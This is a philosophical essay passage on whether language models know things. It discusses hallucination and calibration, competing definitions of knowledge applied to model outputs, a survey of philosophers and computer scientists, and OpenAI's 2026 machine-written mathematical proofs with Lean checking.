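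In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why a model might guess so much. They start with training on text, which includes facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict this text to be wrong about at least a fifth of birthdays. The model could avoid these errors by always producing "I don't know", but then it would be bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays.

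Further training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think that it often fails to because most of the influential tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure of an answer should therefore give it, since it can gain a point and has nothing to lose. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If its probability of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

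p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so guessing at 10 per cent would be a very bad idea.

For this to work, the model must be *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text, but less so after its further training. Calibration is not the same as knowledge, since someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but never knows how the coin will land. But a calibrated system can use its confidence to give only the answers that are likely to be right.

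Knowing when to abstain should therefore count toward instrumental knowledge, but only for the questions a system answers. If a chatbot answers questions about gardens only when it is very likely to be right, that is a reason to say it knows where Koraku-en is when it outputs "Okayama". Its silence about an obscure garden doesn't mean it knows anything about that garden, because a program that never answered any question would make no errors and still know nothing.

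### A new account or an old condition?

Paul adds requirements of success and reliability to the view she takes from Stalnaker. The first rules out the robot that avoids an empty corridor, and the second rules out the robot with a stuck sensor.

These additions bring instrumental knowledge close to the traditional definition of knowledge. It still requires truth, but instrumental belief replaces belief, and reliability replaces justification, as some philosophers already thought it should. So Gettier cases come back as well. Suppose our chatbot is reliable about famous gardens, but its answer about Koraku-en comes from a novel whose author put the garden in Okayama without checking where it was. The answer is true, but only by luck. Paul could say that this is good enough for an instrument, but then instrumental knowledge is compatible with a kind of luck that nearly everyone thinks rules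 out knowledge.

A system has instrumental knowledge *for a task*, which is not how we normally talk about knowing a fact. If you know that Koraku-en is in Okayama when you are doing a quiz, you also know it when you are planning a holiday. A chatbot might answer the quiz question correctly and then write an itinerary that puts Okayama's Koraku-en within walking distance of a hotel in Kyoto. Paul can say that it knows where the garden is for the purpose of answering questions, but not for the purpose of planning trips. That fairly describes what the chatbot can do, but it sounds more like having one skill and lacking another than like knowing a fact. If a later chatbot also gets the itinerary right, books the correct train and notices that a friend's directions to the garden must be wrong, it is using the same fact for all these purposes, and there is less and less reason to call its knowledge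 merely instrumental.

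## How the accounts judge the same machine output

Whether a chatbot knows where Koraku-en is can depend on which account of knowledge you accept. We can see how much by keeping the output the same and changing the account. Fierro and colleagues did this in 2024 with definitions from five philosophers, which they restated to apply to a language model.

### Five definitions and a platypus

| Definition | A model knows *p* if and only if | Credited to |
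|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p*, believes whatever follows from *p*, and believes nothing that rules *p* out | Crispin Sartwell |
| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model believes *p*, and it can supply a rationale for *p*, perhaps with the help of other methods | Robert Nozick |
| One of a kind | the model's "knowledge bank" includes *p* | Timothy Williamson |
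| Virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* only because it aims at the truth | Linda Zagzebski |
| Prediction | the model probably knows *p* by the true-belief definition, and probably also knows the relevant claims that follow from *p* | J. L. Austin |

In this scheme, a model believes a claim if its confidence in the claim is high compared with the alternatives. Nozick is an odd choice for justified true belief, because his account drops justification and instead requires that the belief would have changed if the facts had been different.

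Zagzebski uses the virtue definition to deal with Gettier cases. In her example, a conscientious judge convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence. Somebody then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. He did everything a good judge should and got the right result, but his good conduct isn't why he got it. It is hard to say what in a language model would correspond to his conscientiousness. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing a claim to the training text it came from and using a probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable from unreliable text.

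Their worked example is the claim that platypuses are mammals. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is now an old model and was a small one even in 2024, so the example shows how to apply the definitions and not what models can do today. The model's answers included the following:

- Platypuses are mammals.
- Platypuses have fur.
- Mammals do not lay eggs.
- Platypuses lay eggs.

The last two answers together imply that platypuses aren't mammals. The model therefore believes something that rules out their being mammals, so by the true-belief definition it doesn't know that they are. By the definition that requires justification, it does know, because when the researchers asked it to explain step by step, it correctly listed what platypuses share with other mammals, such as producing milk. It also knows by the prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly every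 mammal and so will rarely lead to a mistake.

The contradiction may not be real. Someone who says that birds fly and penguins don't isn't contradicting herself, because "birds fly" allows for exceptions. In the model's step-by-step answer, egg-laying sets platypuses apart from "most other mammals", which suggests that the model's rule also allowed for exceptions. The obvious follow-up question is whether *any* mammals lay eggs.

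The favourable verdicts are also weaker than they look. A correct explanation shows that the model can produce a good reason, but it had already answered "yes" to a separate prompt without giving one, so we don't know whether the reason had anything to do with that answer. For prediction, Fierro and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.95 in their formal definition. If we apply this to a sample of consequences, a model that got one in twenty wrong would fail. They tried only a couple, and they say a real test would need many more.

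### What the philosophers were rejecting

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, whom they recruited mainly through mailing lists and research groups. About half were philosophers and 36 per cent were computer scientists. They rated informal statements of the five definitions from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement). Counting 1 and 2 as disagreement and 4 and 5 as agreement, the main results were:

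| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| One of a kind | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Nearly half of the philosophers accepted justified true belief, which is surprising sixty years after Gettier. Some of the other ratings may reflect how the researchers worded the definitions. For brevity, they left out the requirement that a true belief fit with everything else the model believes, and without it the true-belief definition counts many lucky beliefs as knowledge. The prediction definition contained the word "useful", and they think some people may have taken it to mean that all knowledge has to serve some immediate goal. This definition is the closest of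 the five to the theory account, but because some people may have misread it, we can't infer much about how philosophers would judge that account from the 60 per cent who disagreed.

The 84 per cent doesn't show that philosophers overwhelmingly reject Williamson's view, because the definition they rated isn't his. Fierro and colleagues describe him as a relativist who thinks that whether a claim is true depends on the agent. But he holds that nobody can know something false, however true it seems to them, as with the citizen who hadn't heard about Lincoln's death.

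The "knowledge bank" isn't Williamson's idea either. Fierro and colleagues compare it to a box inside the system from which one can take the known propositions. Two people who were exactly alike inside would have the same propositions in their boxes, but according to Williamson one could know that it is raining while the other didn't. The proposed definition also has no truth condition, and the paper's logical appendix explicitly gives up the rule that whatever is known is true, which is central to Williamson's account.

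The paper is right that Williamson thinks knowledge can't be analysed and that he explains belief in terms of knowledge. If the survey statement followed the definition, about 45 philosophers rejected the claim that to know something is to have it in an internal store, whether or not it is true. Williamson would have rejected that claim too. Some of the 45 probably also disagree with his real thesis, but we can't tell how many from these ratings.

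The survey then asked directly about language models. Among the philosophers, 11 per cent said that models know things now and 54 per cent said that they don't. Among the computer scientists, 34 per cent said that they do and 31 per cent said that they don't. Asked whether models could know things in theory, 24 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 33 per cent said no, compared with 55 and 21 per cent of the computer scientists. The first question was about models in 2024, so its answers are probably more dated than the answers about theory. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know, but the researchers deliberately worded that question so that it could include animals.

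People who disagree about whether models know things may have different definitions of knowledge in mind, as Fierro and colleagues suggest. They may also be thinking of different outputs.

### Five outputs

The state-of-mind account, the theory account and L. A. Paul's instrumental account can be compared on five kinds of output:

- **A correct guess.** Someone asks a model for the birthday of an obscure botanist. The model gives every date about the same probability, the program picks 14 March at random, and that happens to be right.
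- **A memorised sentence.** A model completes "Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in" with "1494", which is correct. Asked "What year is the Treaty of Tordesillas from?", it outputs "1479".
- **A wrong answer over a right internal state.** A model outputs that BMW makes the Volvo B58 bus, although a probe on its internal state ranks "Volvo Buses" highest.
- **A consequence of a false theory.** A model trained only on physics published before 1887 confidently predicts the result of an experiment by applying the aether theory of light, and the prediction is false.
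- **A new theorem.** A model outputs a correct proof of something nobody had proved before. In one version a computer has checked the proof, and in the other nobody has.

The verdicts in the state-of-mind column assume that a language model can have states of mind. Anyone who denies this would answer "no" in every row.

| Output | State of mind | Theory | Instrumental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | No: it could easily have been wrong | No: the date isn't connected to anything else | No: the model rarely gets such dates right |
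| Memorised sentence | Probably not: the model seems to have the words and not the fact | No: a change of wording is enough to lose the claim | Only if the task is to complete that sentence |
| Wrong answer, right internal state | Possibly: people can know what they fail to say | No, unless the model relies on the right answer elsewhere | No: it fails at the task |
| Consequence of a false theory | No: it is false | No, but only because of the truth condition | No: it is false |
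| New theorem, checked proof | Yes, if the model grasped the proof | Yes, for a system that relies on the theorem | Yes, for the model and the checker together |
| New theorem, correct but unchecked proof | Yes, if the model grasped the proof | Not yet | Depends on how often the model's proofs are right |

All three accounts deny that the guess is knowledge, so the difficulty is telling that it was a guess. You could ask again and see whether the date changes, or remove the botanist's name from the question and see whether the model still gives the same date. Fierro and colleagues mention work that uses a similar test, excluding any fact that a model can predict correctly without a crucial part of the input. The probabilities the model assigns to each date also help. If it had given 14 March two per cent and spread the rest evenly, that date would have been about seven times as likely as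 any other. The model would evidently have picked up something about the botanist, but the program would still output the wrong birthday 49 times out of 50.

The treaty case is harder to judge. Williamson requires a knower to grasp the proposition, and the model may only be repeating a string of words. But people who know a date also sometimes fail to recall it when asked in an unexpected way, and we don't conclude that they never knew it. One failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge, and the verdict should change from "probably not" to "no" only if the model fails most rewordings of the question.

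Paul's account is more favorable to this model, since a program that always completes the sentence correctly is reliable at completing it. Her verdict matches the usual practice in machine learning, where, as Fierro and colleagues point out, one wording that gets the right answer is enough. But it's not clear how this helps anyone, because a person who has received both "1494" and "1479" can't tell which to trust unless she already knows when the countries signed the treaty.

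The bus is the only case in which the state-of-mind account attributes knowledge more readily than either of the others. If Albert can know when Elizabeth died while thinking he is guessing, perhaps a model can know who makes a bus while outputting something else. Albert gives the right answer, though, so a closer comparison is a woman who calls her new neighbour by the wrong name. We say she knew his name all along if she corrects herself a moment later, or if she had addressed a card to him correctly that morning.

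A model could also give the wrong answer but act on the right one. For example, an agent might answer "BMW" in a quiz but order spare parts for the bus from Volvo. The theory account could count this agent as knowing who makes the bus, because it relies on the right answer when it acts. If the right answer affects nothing the model does, only the state-of-mind account could still count it as knowing, and even then it's hard to see what would make its internal state knowledge, or even belief.

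One could also build the probe into the system, so that the program outputs whichever answer the probe ranks highest. This new system would get the bus right. But it wouldn't be reliable enough to have instrumental knowledge, since choosing answers this way made the models Gekhman and colleagues tested only slightly more accurate.

### Right and wrong answers from a false theory

The physics example depends on Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment. If light is a wave in the aether and the Earth is moving through the aether, light should take slightly longer to travel back and forth along the direction of the Earth's motion than across it. Michelson and Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves in the two directions and recombined them, which produced a pattern of light and dark bands. When they turned the apparatus, the bands should have shifted by about 0.4 of the distance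 between adjacent bands. Any shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that.

A model trained on earlier physics might well output "0.4". It would give the same answer however the question was worded, it could explain that answer, and the answer would fit with its other outputs about light. Nobody could have faulted it before the experiment. On the theory account, this output is as close to knowledge as a false claim can be. The account rules it out only through the condition that had to be added to meet Laudan's objection.

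False theories can give us knowledge, as Newton's does when an engineer uses it to calculate the load on a bridge. In 1715, Edmond Halley used the same theory to predict when a solar eclipse would darken London, and he was right to within about four minutes. He clearly knew there would be an eclipse that morning. If a model did the same calculation today, the theory account and the instrumental account would both count the result as knowledge, because the prediction is true and the method is extremely reliable.

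Halley's belief about the eclipse is a problem for the old idea that a belief can't be knowledge if it rests on a false step. It rests on one, as does Smith's belief about the coins. But Smith's false step was badly wrong and his conclusion was true by coincidence, whereas Newton's laws were so nearly right about the Moon that Halley could hardly have been wrong about the day. Williamson's safety requirement, that the belief could not easily have been false, separates the two cases correctly.

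### A theorem that nobody has checked

The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 are real examples of the last kind of output. An unreleased model wrote them, and they fall into 372 groups of related results. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that the manuscripts don't represent 722 solved problems, because a group can contain several proofs of the same result. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results each took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of objects were among the exceptions and didn't follow the standard procedure.

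OpenAI released some of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. A person or program first has to restate the theorem and every definition it uses in Lean, then write the proof in steps small enough for the computer to confirm that each one follows from what came before. Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean. If each group has one main result, that is roughly 156 of 372. OpenAI warns that some of the other 58 per cent may contain errors. The overall figure also doesn't show which famous problems a computer has checked. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims that include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important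 open question in computer science, and a solution to a problem about free group factors from the 1940s. Mathematicians had not confirmed either of them when the article appeared.

A proof that Lean accepts may not prove what people think it does, because Lean checks the proof of a formal statement but doesn't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined a "prime" as any number that is odd or equal to 2, the formal version would be easy to prove, since any even number *n* equals 1 + (*n* − 1) and both parts are odd. Lean would accept this proof, but nobody would learn anything about primes from it. A mathematician would spot this mistake at once, but a subtler one in an unfamiliar definition could be hard to find.

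The three accounts treat the checking differently. On the state-of-mind account, it is only evidence, which changes how sure we can be. Suppose the model finished a correct proof in August and Lean accepted it in October. If the model knew the theorem in October because it had grasped the proof, it already knew the theorem in August, just as a student who has followed a proof knows the result before her teacher marks it.

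The model may not have known the theorem in October. It produced the proof during one long run, which left only a manuscript. Unless OpenAI has since trained the model on the manuscript, the result isn't stored in the model's weights, and the model would have to prove the theorem again if someone asked for it. If the model ever knew the theorem, it may have known it only during that run. The manuscript, like the books in Popper's library, is available to anyone who can read it.

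On the theory account, checking a proof provides evidence for the theorem and also establishes its connection to the rest of mathematics, which is as well tested as any body of claims. The theorem is connected through its proof, so the connection isn't established until somebody has tested the proof. The check is a test that the proof could have failed, and once other work relies on the theorem, the theorem meets the remaining conditions. That work doesn't have to be the model's. A mathematician who can't follow a 100-page argument, but sees that Lean has accepted it and that the definitions are right, knows that the theorem is true without knowing why, and can use it in her own work.

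Knowledge of this kind is incomplete. Exame reports that the members of the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted think machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding or for checking by the community. The group has not endorsed the proofs. But understanding why a theorem is true is more than knowing that it is true, so insisting on understanding is no reason to deny that the theorem is known.

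On the instrumental account, a model that works with Lean is an excellent instrument for finding theorems, provided that someone also checks the definitions. Without Lean, its value as an instrument depends on how often its proofs are right, and nobody has a good figure for that yet. By 7 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science. That is about 2 per cent of the total, but it counts only flaws found within a day, and some of the revisions merely clarified conditions. The 4,000 problems don't provide a rate either. International Business Times reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the published proofs reflect the company's selection as well as the model's skill.

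OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts over a sign error in a proof, presumably because all three depended on the same step. When claims are connected, those that depend on a faulty step should be withdrawn together. The theorems may still be true. If someone repairs the argument and one of them turns out to be true, then the model output a true theorem with a detailed argument for it, but didn't know it because the argument didn't work.
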